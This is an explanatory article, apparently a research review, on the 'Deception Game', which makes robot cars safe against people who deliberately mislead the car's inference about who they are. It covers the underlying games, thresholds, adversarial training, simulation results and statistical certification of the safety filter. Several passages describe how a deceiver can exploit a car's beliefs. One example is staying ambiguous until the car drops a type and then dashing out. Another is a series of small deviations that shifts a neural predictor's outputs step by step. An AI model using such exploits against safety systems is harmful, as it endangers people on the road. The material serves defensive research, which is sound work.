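| −1 | 2 | 12% | −2 to 2 |
| −8 | −4 | 98% | −8 to 0 |

After the second slow step, the car's belief that it faces a Segway falls below the threshold, so the car stops guarding against the Segway's actions. The fast step then violates the inference hypothesis, because −8 lies outside the range the car still guards against. The belief in a Segway jumps to 98%, but one step too late, and the car may already have driven into a position that is safe only if the person in the road is a pedestrian.

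### The game over positions and beliefs

Hu and colleagues now rewrite the Isaacs equation for the joint state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ g(z),\; \max\big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o \in \widehat{\mathcal{U}}^o(z)} V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o)\big) \big\} \Big\}$$

The opponent can now choose only controls within the inferred bound, and the next state now includes the next belief. The full version also lets the opponent choose the worst disturbance to the car's motion and the worst sensor noise, within fixed limits.

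If the car starts in a joint state whose value is zero or more, and every action the person takes lies within the inferred control bound, the car's best policy is guaranteed to reach the target without entering the failure set, whether or not the person is hostile. This guarantee requires an exact solution of the equation and correct models of how the car and the person move.

The car can stay safe even when its belief is wrong. A rider who walks their Segway across at −1 will lead the car to believe they are a pedestrian, but the car stays safe as long as they keep moving like one. When the car's belief gives the two types even odds, the game lets the opponent mix their actions from one step to the next. No real person could do this, so the game is more cautious than it needs to be in this respect.

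#### Why every action does two jobs

The opponent's action appears in both rows of the joint rule because it moves the person and also gives the car evidence to learn from. In the worked example, a step at −2 brings the person closer to the car's path while keeping the belief at 50%, so a later dash at −8 remains possible. A step at −1 moves the person less and makes the car more confident that it is facing a pedestrian. Once the car has ruled out the Segway, the game no longer allows the opponent its fastest actions, so an opponent that plans ahead has a strong reason to stay ambiguous until it can attack.

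The car's action appears only in the physical row, so it can't directly change the car's belief. But the car can move to a place where the person has to reveal information to remain a threat. In the simulated trial in which the person switched between a pedestrian's and a rider's movements for 4.4 seconds, the car ended the stalemate by deliberately turning left. The person followed by moving up the road's width, a direction in which a rider can't move, and this revealed that they were a pedestrian. With the illustrative numbers above, one step at +2 would cut the Segway's probability from 50% to under 2%. A pedestrian can't move back down quickly, so the car turned right and passed in front.

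The car probes to learn the person's type because the same positions can have a higher safety value when that type is known. The equation has no separate reward for gathering information. Control engineers call actions that both steer a system and reveal something about it *dual control*, a term that goes back to A. A. Feldbaum's work in 1960.

#### What the robot learns

The designer fixes the failure set in advance, so the car does not learn what counts as harm. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) makes the failure conditions part of the *operational design domain*, the specification of where a robot will work. For example, leaving the road is a failure regardless of the car's belief about the person.

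The designer also fixes the list of types, each type's possible actions, the threshold and the learning rule. During an encounter, the car updates only the probability of each type. These probabilities determine which actions it guards against, and therefore which positions are safe. A position ten metres from a slow-moving person may be safe when the car is confident they are on foot but unsafe when they might be on a Segway, even though the failure set is the same.

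This also limits what the car can learn. Someone cycling at 5 metres per second in the positive direction fits neither type. Bayesian updating would lead the car to assign almost all the probability to the pedestrian type, which is the closer of the two, so it would keep guarding against a top speed of 2 metres per second. Adding cyclists to the list of types would correct this, but observing the person for longer would not.

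### Three simpler policies

Hu and colleagues compare the Deception Game with three baselines. One is the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) policy, in which the car picks the most probable type at each planning step and follows the ordinary safety policy for that type alone. If the probability that the person is a pedestrian is 51%, the car ignores the possibility that the person is a rider. The policy is fast, but it fails whenever the person turns out to be the other type at a bad moment.

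*Contingency planning* lies between betting on the person's most likely type and the robust policy, which never rules out a type. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver approaching a jaywalker in the middle of the road who may go left or right. A gambler would bet on the more likely direction. If the odds are even, that puts the car on a collision course half the time. A very cautious driver would stop. An experienced driver slows down a little and keeps both routes open until the jaywalker commits to a direction.

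Their planner reproduces the experienced driver's behaviour. It computes one trajectory for each type, requires all the trajectories to begin with the same actions, and minimises their average cost, weighted by the belief. The trajectories may separate after a *branching time*, when the planner assumes that the robot will know the type for certain. The planner produces the gambler's plans if the branching time is immediate, and the cautious driver's plans if it is at the end of the planning period.

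The planner does not account for deception. The jaywalker in the model pursues their own goal and does not care what the car believes, so the car's uncertainty ends by the branching time. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) also assumes certainty after the branching time. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing uncertainty about different agents to end at different times. This raised the success rate from 66% to 94% in 100 simulated encounters, but the plan still relies on each agent's intent becoming clear.

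Bajcsy and colleagues had already shown the danger of branching a plan too early. Their simulated car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that might go straight or turn. With a guessed branching time of about a third of a second and a starting belief that favoured the wrong manoeuvre, the cars' closest gap averaged −1.55 metres, meaning they overlapped. Setting the branching time to the longest the robot could need to become 90% confident raised the average gap to 0.54 metres, and the car still ended up closer to its goal than one that guarded against both manoeuvres throughout.

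That remedy works only if there is a limit on how long the other agent can stay ambiguous. The worked crossing example has no such limit, because someone moving at −2 never gives the car any evidence of their type. A plan that waited for certainty would never branch, so the car would fall back on the robust policy. The Deception Game doesn't require a time by which the car will know the person's type, because its calculation allows for the person staying ambiguous throughout.

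In Hu and colleagues' contingency baseline, the car guards against all types at or above the threshold and permanently discards any type that falls below it. This is harsher than Peters and colleagues' planner, which updates its belief each time it replans, so poor results for the baseline do not all count against contingency games. In the worked example, the policies guard against the following types:

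| Policy | At even odds | After two steps at −1 | After the step at −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest type | Either one, but not both | Pedestrian | Rider |
| Contingency baseline | Both | Pedestrian | Rider already discarded for good |
| Robust | Both | Both | Both |
| Deception Game | Both | Pedestrian | Rider |

In the last two columns, the Deception Game and the likeliest-type policy guard against the same types but can still choose different actions. The likeliest-type policy plans as if its current guess will never change, while a car playing the Deception Game avoids positions from which it couldn't recover if the person's permitted actions changed the car's belief.

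Hu and colleagues stress this ability to bring back types that the robot has set aside. It matters when there are nine possible destinations, because someone walking towards one can gradually make another look likely. The ability is weaker in the two-type example. No velocity that a pedestrian can reach is evidence for a Segway rider, because a step at −2 is neutral and all the others favour the pedestrian. Once the car has set the rider type aside, only sensor noise or a broken inference hypothesis can bring it back. The pedestrian type can return without either, because a rider may also move slowly.

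### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of zero gives the robust policy, but small thresholds approach that limit slowly. The table gives the number of steps at −1 that a rider would need, from even odds, to make the car drop the Segway:

| Threshold | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 7 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Making the threshold 200 times smaller means the person has to pretend for only five more steps, which is half a second at ten observations per second. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds at every step, so consistent pretending quickly makes the person's true intention look improbable. A designer who picks 0.001 because it sounds cautious may get much less protection than they expect.

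Raising the threshold makes the car drop types sooner. The opponent then has fewer permitted actions, so more states count as safe and the car can move more freely, but the guarantee covers less of what a person might do. With two types and a threshold just under 0.5, the car almost always guards against only the more likely one, though it still plans for its belief to change. If the threshold were above 0.5 and the car considered both types equally likely, both would fall below it. The opponent would then have no permitted action, and the calculation would be meaningless. To rule this out for every belief, a single threshold for *n* types must be at most 1/*n*, which is about 0.11 for nine destinations. Hu and colleagues used 0.05 in one run with nine.

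They suggest choosing the threshold by testing the robot's inference on a large dataset, or having the component that supplies the predictions specify it as part of a contract about how reliable they are. But ordinary road data will mostly show people who aren't trying to fool the car, so a threshold that suits them may be too high for someone who is.

The subscript in $\epsilon_\theta$ also allows a different threshold for each type. Missing a rider is more dangerous than missing a pedestrian, because the rider can cover four times the distance in a step. A designer could set the Segway's threshold to zero and keep 0.2 for the pedestrian. The car would then always allow for someone crossing at 8 metres per second, and would save effort only when it could rule out someone turning back. This gives up most of the speed gained from learning, but a designer might accept that if several types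 are dangerous and only one is catastrophic.

### Does the hypothesis assume away the best lies?

The most effective way to deceive the car at the crossing is to walk convincingly enough that it rules out a rider, and then dash. The inference hypothesis excludes this case. The game covers a person who keeps the car unsure, and one who misleads it without pushing the probability it assigns to their real type below the threshold, but the guarantee no longer holds once someone has fooled the car completely and takes advantage of it.

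In simulation, Hu's trained opponent kept the car's belief about its type close to even odds. During training, the opponent could use a type's actions only while the car still considered that type likely enough, so convincing the car of the wrong type would have taken away the opponent's own best moves. An opponent trained without that restriction might well prefer to convince the car of the wrong type. The simulations therefore show that ambiguity works under the rules of the game, but they give little evidence about whether a real deceiver would choose it.

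Hu and colleagues reply that the restriction is "not causal, but inferential". They assume that dangerous behaviour normally leaves evidence before it becomes dangerous, not that the car's belief stops anyone from moving. A car may start out nearly certain that people don't cross highways, but a person has to approach the road before crossing it, and the car should have detected this by the time they step out. On this view the hypothesis is a claim about the quality of the robot's inference, which engineers can test and improve.

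The reply is convincing for a person's destination, because where they walk gives evidence of it. It is less convincing for a Segway in the crossing model, because the simulated person can go from −1 to −8 in a single step with no warning. Real riders have to speed up, which gives the car some evidence as they do. But a long period of slow movement, deliberate or not, can cancel out that advantage.

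Suppose an honest rider waits at the roadside for ten seconds while the car observes them ten times a second. In this model, no behaviour is more typical of a pedestrian than standing still, so each observation adds 2 to the log-odds that the rider is a pedestrian, or 200 in total. If the rider then sets off at −8, each step subtracts only 6. The car needs 34 steps to raise the probability of a Segway back above a threshold of 0.2. By then the rider has travelled 27 metres and crossed the road.

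A delay of one step is therefore close to the best case. One way to avoid longer delays is to keep every type's probability from falling below, say, 1%. A single step at −8 would then bring the Segway's probability back to about 80%, however long the rider had waited, so the car would be one step late instead of several seconds late. The Deception Game works with many learning rules, so the designer can include this floor in $f_L$ and solve the game with it.

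Hu and colleagues also simulated a case in which the person breaks the hypothesis. The car began 92% sure that the person would not cross, and gave the eight other destinations 1% each, below the 5% threshold. The person crossed anyway, and the car began considering the right destination again as evidence accumulated. At six seconds, the person broke the hypothesis by abruptly reversing towards a destination that the car had set aside. The car updated its belief in time to slow down, pass safely and reach its target.

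The three baselines did worse from the same starting point. The car that trusted the most likely type hit the person at 6.2 seconds, and the contingency car hit the person at 6.7 seconds. The robust car stopped and had still not got past the person after ten seconds. This is a single example, and Hu and colleagues claim only "some practical robustness" from it. Over many trials, failures rose sharply when the simulated person was free to behave in ways the hypothesis ruled out.

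Hu has since conceded that the hypothesis "may be too strong to hold in practice". Slow inference or badly chosen thresholds and action limits can leave a person's real action outside the range the car guards against. The guarantee also needs an exact value for every joint state. Grids of such values become impractical beyond about seven dimensions, and the crossing with nine destinations has eighteen.

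## Training the policy for large problems, and what the simulations showed

To solve the game exactly, a computer stores a safety value at every point of a grid covering all combinations of positions, speeds and beliefs. Each added variable multiplies the number of points. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) needed about 91 million values for a simulated race car with five variables, or roughly 39 points per variable. The crossing with nine destinations has eighteen variables, including one probability each for pedestrian and rider and one for each destination. At the same spacing, its grid would need more than 10²⁸ points. Two of these probabilities are redundant because each set must add up to one, but a grid for the remaining sixteen variables would still be impractical.

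A neural network can approximate the values with far fewer numbers. Hsu and colleagues used about 70,000 parameters for the race car instead of the 91 million stored values. Nobody can work out the right parameters directly, so a program finds them by trial and error in simulation, a technique called reinforcement learning.

### How ISAACS trains both sides

ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) trains three networks together. The *controller* chooses the car's actions, the *adversary* chooses actions meant to make the car fail, and the *critic* estimates the safety value that results from both sets of actions. For the race car, the adversary represents wind and modelling errors that push the car off course, while in the Deception Game it represents the person.

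Each training episode starts from a random state. The program records every step, including the safety margin *g′* that results, and then moves the critic's estimate towards this target:

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g' + \gamma \min\{g',\, Q'\}$$

*Q′* is the critic's estimate of the safety value from the next step onward, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The first term gives some extra weight to the present margin, which is known exactly, and this keeps errors in the critic's estimates from compounding. The second term applies the rule that the safety value is the smaller of the present margin and the value that follows. If the present margin is 3 metres, *Q′* is 1 metre and γ is 0.9, the target is 1.2 metres. As γ approaches 1, the target approaches the undiscounted answer of 1 metre.

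Next, the program adjusts the controller to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary to lower it. It updates the adversary several times for each controller update, which preserves the adversary's advantage of responding to the car. It also keeps a leaderboard of past controllers and adversaries. Each episode's adversary is drawn from this leaderboard, favouring those that win most often. Otherwise the controller might learn to beat only the latest adversary.

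Hu and colleagues adapted this training to deception in two ways. First, at every simulated step, the program runs the same inference algorithm that the car will use on the road and passes the resulting belief to the networks. The program uses only the algorithm's output, so nobody has to write the algorithm as an equation. Second, the simulator replaces any adversary action outside the inferred control bound with a permitted one close to it. If the car has set aside the Segway type and the adversary tries to cross at −8 metres per second, it crosses at −2 instead.

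Hsu and colleagues chose a race car model with five variables so that they could compare the trained networks with an exact solution. Against the exact worst-case adversary, the trained controller failed from 10.4% of the states in which a perfect controller would have stayed safe. Against the trained adversary, which was also imperfect, the trained controller survived from 12% of the states in which the exact adversary would have beaten it. A test against a trained adversary can therefore miss states from which the car could crash.

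Their remedy is to check each proposed action before the car takes it. The check simulates the car's fallback manoeuvre for the next 50 steps under every allowed disturbance, and blocks the action if any disturbance could cause a failure. This prevented every failure in their tests, whereas relying on the critic's estimate alone kept the car safe 94% of the time. But the disturbances in those tests were small. At the crossing, a person who might move at anything from −8 to 2 metres per second could be anywhere in a 50-metre band after the same five seconds, so the check would block almost every action unless it also used the car's belief. Hu and colleagues ran their trained policies without the check, so those policies have no safety guarantee.

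### The small crossing, solved on a grid

Hu and colleagues first tested a crossing small enough to solve without training. They described the car with three variables, restricted the person to a line across the road, and used one more variable for the probability that the person was a pedestrian. They computed all four policies on grids of the same resolution, so training errors can't explain the differences between them. They then tested each policy on the same 1,000 random combinations of starting state, initial belief and hidden type.

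| Policy | Failures when the person keeps to the inference hypothesis | Average time | Failures when the person may break it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis holds, the Deception Game is as safe as the robust policy and only a quarter of a second slower than the policy that plans for the most likely type. When the person may break the hypothesis, the Deception Game had 33 failures in 1,000 trials, against 37 for contingency planning. That difference could easily be chance, though Hu and colleagues count it as an advantage. Only the robust policy does no worse when the hypothesis fails.

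### The full crossing, with trained policies

For the full crossing, with its eighteen variables, Hu and colleagues trained the policies and tested them against four kinds of simulated person:

- The restricted deceiver is the adversary from the Deception Game's own training. It sees the car's belief, and the simulator keeps its actions within the inferred control bound.
- The unrestricted deceiver is the same network without that limit.
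- The physical attacker tries to make the car fail but ignores its belief. It trained against a car that guards against every type.
- The ordinary pedestrian heads for a random destination, with some noise in their movements.

Each entry below gives the failure rate over 1,000 trials. The figure in brackets is the share of trials the car did not complete, either because it failed or ran out of time after ten seconds.

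| Simulated person | Likeliest type | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted deceiver | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Unrestricted deceiver | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Physical attacker | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1% (1.5%) |
| Ordinary pedestrian | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

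The Deception Game does best against three of the four types of pedestrian. Even with an ordinary pedestrian, the robust car fails ten times as often and finishes no more than half its trials. The attacker that ignores the car's belief has little effect on the cars that learn, while the restricted deceiver makes the contingency car fail about twenty times as often. Testing a learning car only against physically aggressive people would therefore miss most of the danger.

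Against the unrestricted deceiver, the robust car fails far less often, but it leaves 84.4% of trials uncompleted, nearly all because it ran out of time. On these figures, the robust car does better overall if one failure is worse than about 2.7 time-outs, and a collision with a person is far worse than that.

Few people at a real crossing would behave like this network, so the comparison also depends on how common deceivers are. If everyone is either an ordinary pedestrian or an unrestricted deceiver, the Deception Game car fails less often overall than the robust car when fewer than about one person in seven is a deceiver. This threshold depends heavily on the robust car's 5.2% failure rate with ordinary pedestrians, which better training might reduce. If the robust car never failed, as in the small crossing, the Deception Game's only advantage would be speed.

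The Deception Game's failure rate could also exceed the 36.4% measured against this deceiver if the deceiver were trained without the restriction. Hu and colleagues removed the restriction only after training, so the network was still choosing actions it had learned while the simulator was correcting them.

An unrestricted deceiver also played the person in the earlier example where the car started 92% sure that nobody would cross. The car recovered from a broken assumption in that run, but the table shows how often it doesn't. The robust car got stuck in that example because the person walked to the middle of the road, leaving no gap on either side that the car could guarantee was safe.

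### Why the robust policy fails at all

A policy that guards against everything should never fail from a position where safety is possible, and the exact policy for the small crossing never did. The failures in the full crossing must therefore come from imperfect training, starting positions that no policy could make safe against every type, or both.

The table shows two signs of imperfect training. First, the robust car failed in 7.4% of trials against the physical attacker, which had trained against a similar car, but in 22.3% against the restricted deceiver, which had not. A perfect robust policy would not depend on having practised against a particular opponent. Second, the car failed less often when the deceiver had more freedom. That couldn't happen if the deceiver played perfectly, because it could always ignore the extra options.

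Guarding against every action may also make training harder. Hu warns that a network trained this way can learn a safe set much smaller than the true one, which leaves the car with few manoeuvres that count as safe. A car that swerves off the road to avoid someone who never dashes out has also failed, even though it hit nobody. The published rates for the crossing don't separate collisions from road departures.

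### Steering a neural predictor

Real driving systems often predict movement with large neural networks that have no explicit list of types. Hu and colleagues tested whether their method could work with such a network, using a junction from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The car had to cross the junction while an oncoming car, controlled by the adversary, tried to stop it.

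The car's learner was Motion Transformer, a network that takes the last 1.1 seconds of a scene and outputs 64 possible paths for another vehicle over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. Hu and colleagues treated each path as a type and worked out the acceleration and steering it implied. The adversary could depart from a predicted action by up to 2 metres per second squared in acceleration and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in steering, and the car ignored any path whose probability was below 5%. Each path had three belief variables, two for its action and one for its probability, which made 192 in total. Eight more variables described the two cars' motion, so the joint state had 200.

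Training was harder here. The controller first had to learn to stay on the road and reach its target, and only then met the adversary, because training was unstable otherwise. Hu and colleagues also split the critic into one network for the road and another for the encounter.

In one run, the oncoming car suddenly turned left across the junction. The Deception Game car had slowed early to leave room and passed safely. The robust car also got through, but swerved more violently. A third car, which replanned at every step but treated each new set of predictions as correct, crashed. In two further encounters, the robust car found no acceptable action and left the road, and the replanning car crashed again.

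The replanning car failed because the adversary could change the car's predictions. The adversary first deviated slightly from a predicted path, staying within the permitted margin. Motion Transformer then included that movement in the scene's history, and its new predictions were closer to where the adversary wanted to go. The permitted margin moved with the predictions, so the adversary could deviate a little further at the next step. A series of small deviations, each plausible in itself, soon brought the adversary into the car's path. Hu and colleagues conclude that frequent replanning is not enough, even with a state-of-the-art predictor, if the car doesn't also plan for how its predictions might change.

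A deceiver can exploit this without knowing anything about types or probabilities, because training automatically finds the small movements that shift the predictions. There is less evidence that the Deception Game defends well against such a deceiver. Hu and colleagues illustrated runs at one junction, with a target and failure set they drew by hand, but reported no failure rates. They also replayed the recorded movements of a real, non-hostile driver, and all three cars got through.

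### Other ways to solve worst-case games

Adversarial training may never converge, because the controller and the adversary keep adapting to each other while the critic is evaluating a game that keeps changing. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating the training as a Stackelberg game. The critic leads, and each change to it takes into account how the controller and the adversary will respond. The adversary also learns faster than the controller.

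Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The proof doesn't show how to get close, or whether a better equilibrium exists elsewhere. In ISAACS-style training, calculating the critic's update in full takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary update, but an approximation cuts this to about 1.8 times.

In one set of tests, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while an adversary pushed against it. MAGICS controllers won 67% to 79% of games, depending on how the adversary had been trained, compared with 53% to 60% for conventionally trained controllers. Wang and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot with 36 state variables to stay on its feet while someone pulled it. The MAGICS robot withstood 25 seconds of pulling that peaked above 120 newtons, although it had trained with only 50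 newtons. A robot trained with ISAACS fell under weaker pulls.

The person in that test was a real opponent, but the robot held no belief about them to exploit. MAGICS also produced stronger adversaries on the pendulum, which is the more interesting finding for deception. Applied to the crossing, it might train both a safer car and a better deceiver to test it with, so measured failure rates could rise even as the car improved. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) presents another solver and tests it over 20,000 simulated encounters with a person who steers towards a collision. That game has only four variables, none of them a belief.

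*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, a 2026 paper by Christie and Losey at Virginia Tech, describes a robot that uses no training and instead adjusts its planned actions while it works. The robot first treats all motion as linear and all costs as quadratic, which gives a quick initial plan, and then improves this plan by random search. An inner loop tries changes to the person's actions and mostly keeps those that make things worse for the robot, while an outer loop tries changes to the robot's actions and mostly keeps those that make things better. Both loops occasionally accept a change in the wrong direction so the search doesn't get stuck.

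The designer limits how far the imagined person can stray from the robot's prediction:

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2 \le \lambda$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the predicted sequence of human actions, *w* is the sequence under consideration, and λ sets the robot's caution. In simulation, a larger λ reduced collisions but made the robot's route longer. Like the Deception Game's threshold, λ helps determine which human actions the robot can neglect. But Christie and Losey's robot, unlike the Deception Game's, doesn't plan for someone manipulating its prediction. If the prediction came from a network like Motion Transformer, a person could shift it in small steps, and the protected range would shift too.

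In a simulated driving task, an exact solution took more than an hour, while Christie and Losey's method planned in real time. It also handled two robot arms working in the same space, a problem with 26 variables. But the random search runs for a limited time, so it can miss the person's most damaging response.

Christie and Losey also tested their method with 24 people, who walked around a room collecting Lego bricks to build a tower while a small drone circled them. The participants had no reason to mislead the drone. It came within half a metre of them significantly less often than a drone using a standard linear-quadratic method, and they rated it as safer and more attentive.

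### Real people

No live people took part in the Deception Game simulations. Programs controlled the deceivers and the ordinary pedestrian, and the driver at the Waymo junction was a recording of a real driver, which couldn't react to the car. The failure rates therefore don't predict how often people would fool such a car.

The rates could be too high because the trained deceiver's network receives the car's exact belief at every step, so the deceiver can change speed just before the probability of a Segway falls below 20%. A real pedestrian would have to guess that belief from how the car moves. The rates could also be too low, because a person can do things that the simulation leaves out, such as waving the car on, looking at a phone or getting off the Segway halfway across.

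## Certifying the policy when the robot's inference can fail

The safety guarantee for the belief-space game holds only if the game is solved exactly and the person never does anything the car has ruled out. Neither condition is assured for a trained policy for the full crossing. In June 2026, Hu proposed certifying such a policy by running the finished safety filter many times in simulation, counting the failures and calculating how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. This guarantee is weaker than the original because it allows some failures and covers only one simulated opponent.

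### From a count of failures to a guarantee

The method uses *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical techniques that use past results to give guarantees about the next case. Suppose a tester has simulated nine crossings and recorded the smallest safety margin in each. If a tenth crossing is simulated in the same way, its margin is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the worst. This argument requires only that the crossings be *exchangeable*, meaning that all orders of the ten results are equally likely, and doesn't require a model of the car or the person.

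Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, used this idea to certify neural safety controllers, and Hu extends their procedure to robots that hold beliefs:

1. Draw *N* starting states at random from those that the network scores as safe. At the crossing, a starting state includes the car's initial belief as well as everyone's position and motion.
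2. Simulate an encounter of fixed length from each one, with the filter switched on.
3. Count the *k* runs in which the safety margin fell below zero.

By the ranking argument, the next run fails with a probability of at most (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1). But that figure is an average over all the batches of runs the tester might have drawn, and this batch may have been a lucky one. Angelopoulos and Bates's *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the true success rate behind any single batch is itself random. The tester allows for this by choosing a small probability β of being misled and finding a failure rate ε that satisfies

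$$\sum_{j \le k} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\; (1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\, \epsilon^{j} \;\le\; \beta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. The smallest ε that satisfies the inequality is the certified limit on the failure rate, and 1 − ε is the certified safety level. For example, if the true failure rate were 3%, a tester would see no failures in 100 runs only 4.8% of the time. So 100 runs without a failure certify a safety level of 97% with 95% confidence.

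Hu sets β to one in 100,000, and this high confidence lowers the certified level only slightly. With 438 failures in 20,000 runs, relaxing β to one in 20 would raise the level from 97.34% to 97.63%. At Hu's confidence level, even 20,000 runs without a failure would certify only 99.94%, and certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million would take about 11.5 million runs without a failure.

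### Certifying the whole safe set

Before certifying anything, Hu reports that at the crossing with nine destinations, the car that learns completed 99.8% of trials and the car that ignores learning completed 37.6%. The safety rates match Hu and colleagues' 2023 results, but the completion rates look much better than those in the 2023 table, which lists 5.9% and 84.6% of trials as incomplete, respectively.

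Unlike the 2023 table, the newer figures count only time-outs as incomplete, so a trial in which the car hit someone counts as completed. Subtracting the failures from the 2023 figures leaves time-out rates of 0.2% with learning and 62.3% without, which match the newer rates to within a rounding difference of 0.1 percentage points. The car reached its target safely in 94.1% of trials with learning and 15.4% without.

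Hu then certified the learning car's filter directly. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and began from a state with a safety value of at least 0.1, and a trained adversary played the person. The certified safety level was 97.34%. Hu also recorded the runs in which the car's inference failed, meaning that the person at some point acted outside the inferred control bound:

| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
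|---|---|---|---|
| Inference held throughout | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Inference failed | 475 | 338 | 71% |
| All runs | 20,000 | 438 | 2.2% |

About one run in forty therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the failures.

A tester who wants to certify a higher safety level can raise the minimum safety value required at the start. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7%. However, a higher minimum shrinks the safe set everywhere, even where the car's inference works well, so the car can use its filter in fewer situations.

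### The joint inference-safety test

Hu instead excludes only the starting states from which inference is likely to fail. A separate classifier predicts from the starting state whether the person's actions will stay within the inferred control bound throughout the encounter. Hu trained it on a million random starting states, each labelled by simulating the encounter. In a test on another 200,000 states, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%.

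The *trusted inference region* contains the states that pass both checks:

$$\Omega_{\delta|h} = \{\, z : V(z) \ge \delta,\; h_L(z) \ge 0 \,\}$$

*V* is the safety value, δ is its required minimum, and $h_L$ is the classifier's score, which is 1 if the classifier predicts that inference will hold and −1 otherwise. If a robot's predictor already outputs a confidence level, a designer could compute the score from that instead.

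The joint inference-safety test repeats the direct procedure with starting states drawn only from this region. With the same minimum safety value of 0.1, 107 of 20,000 runs failed, which certifies a safety level of 99.21%. The certified limit on the failure rate fell from 2.66% to 0.79%.

The classifier's mistakes don't invalidate this result. If it wrongly accepts a starting state, that state can appear in the sample, and any failure that follows is counted. Inference had failed in 101 of the 107 failed runs, so most of the failed runs were cases the classifier had missed.

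Only six failures occurred with sound inference, compared with 100 in the direct test. If the classifier had removed only inference failures, roughly 100 should have remained. It must also be rejecting many starting states that are dangerous for other reasons, which accounts for some of the improvement. It may do so because a car that starts very close to someone has little time either to identify them or to get out of the way.

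Spending the classifier's million extra simulations on direct certification instead would have made very little difference to the comparison. At the same failure rate, even a million runs would certify less than 97.8%, because the failures themselves, rather than a shortage of data, limit what the direct method can certify.

Hu also compared how many starting states each method rejects when both certify the same safety level. The direct method had to require a much higher safety value and rejected far more states than the joint test, whose rejection rate was as low as the classifier's.

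### Outside the trusted region

The car checks once, at the start of the encounter, whether it is in the trusted region. If it is, the filter works as usual. If not, the car either rejects the situation, which in assisted driving means handing control to the human driver, or switches to a more conservative filter certified for that state.

A driverless car has only the second option, but a more conservative filter isn't necessarily safer. In the 2023 trials, the trained robust policy failed more often than the learning policy against the restricted deceiver. The backup filter therefore needs its own certificate, and there may be states where neither filter has one.

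For encounters longer than ten seconds, Hu suggests repeating the check as the car drives. The certified percentage may not apply to these later checks, because it describes randomly drawn starting states, and the states a car reaches mid-encounter can have a different mix of positions and beliefs.

### One opponent, random starts

The 99.21% is an average over starting states, so it doesn't guarantee that level of safety from any particular one. A person who can choose where to stand and when to approach may be able to find the states from which the car tends to fail. The risk also accumulates over repeated encounters, so a car that failed at the certified limit of 0.79% would have a 55% chance of failing at least once in 100 encounters with this opponent.

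The certificate also applies only to the adversary that Hu simulated. Hu acknowledges this but argues that the adversary is highly exploitative, so a less aggressive person should cause no more failures and often fewer. The 2023 results support this argument for milder opponents, since the learning car failed far less often against the physical attacker and the ordinary pedestrian than against the restricted deceiver.

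Hu's reply doesn't cover a more dangerous opponent from the 2023 tests, a deceiver free to take actions that the car had ruled out. Against this deceiver, the failure rate rose to 36.4%. The adversary in the certification runs took such actions in only 2.4% of runs. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 trials didn't have to start in the certified set. Still, certifying the filter against the unrestricted deceiver would show how much the 99.21% figure depends on the choice of opponent. Better still, a tester could train a new adversary against the certified filter, including its classifier, and then certify the filter again.

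### When deployment changes how people behave

Hu also assumes that the actions of the robot and the person do not change the distribution of encounters. The simulated adversary reacts to the car, but this is consistent with the assumption as long as it follows the same rule in every run. The assumption fails if people change their rule after meeting the car. In the worked example with a threshold of 20%, two slow steps were enough to make the car stop guarding against a Segway. People who discovered this could start walking slowly on purpose, and simulations of their earlier behavior would no longer describe them.

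Hu accepts that the guarantee may not hold in that case and points to two papers from November 2025 as ways to extend it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A car keeps clear of a zone around a pedestrian's predicted path, and the designer sets the zone's radius so that the zone contains the real path in 90% of encounters. But changing the radius changes how the car drives, which changes how the pedestrian walks, so the zone may no longer contain the real path 90% of the time.

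In their simulation, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor ignored this. When the designer calibrated the radius only once, the zone contained the pedestrian's real path in almost none of the runs. (This is a failure of prediction and need not mean a collision.) Their remedy is to recalibrate after every batch of encounters and add an allowance for how people might react to the new policy:

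$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + s\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

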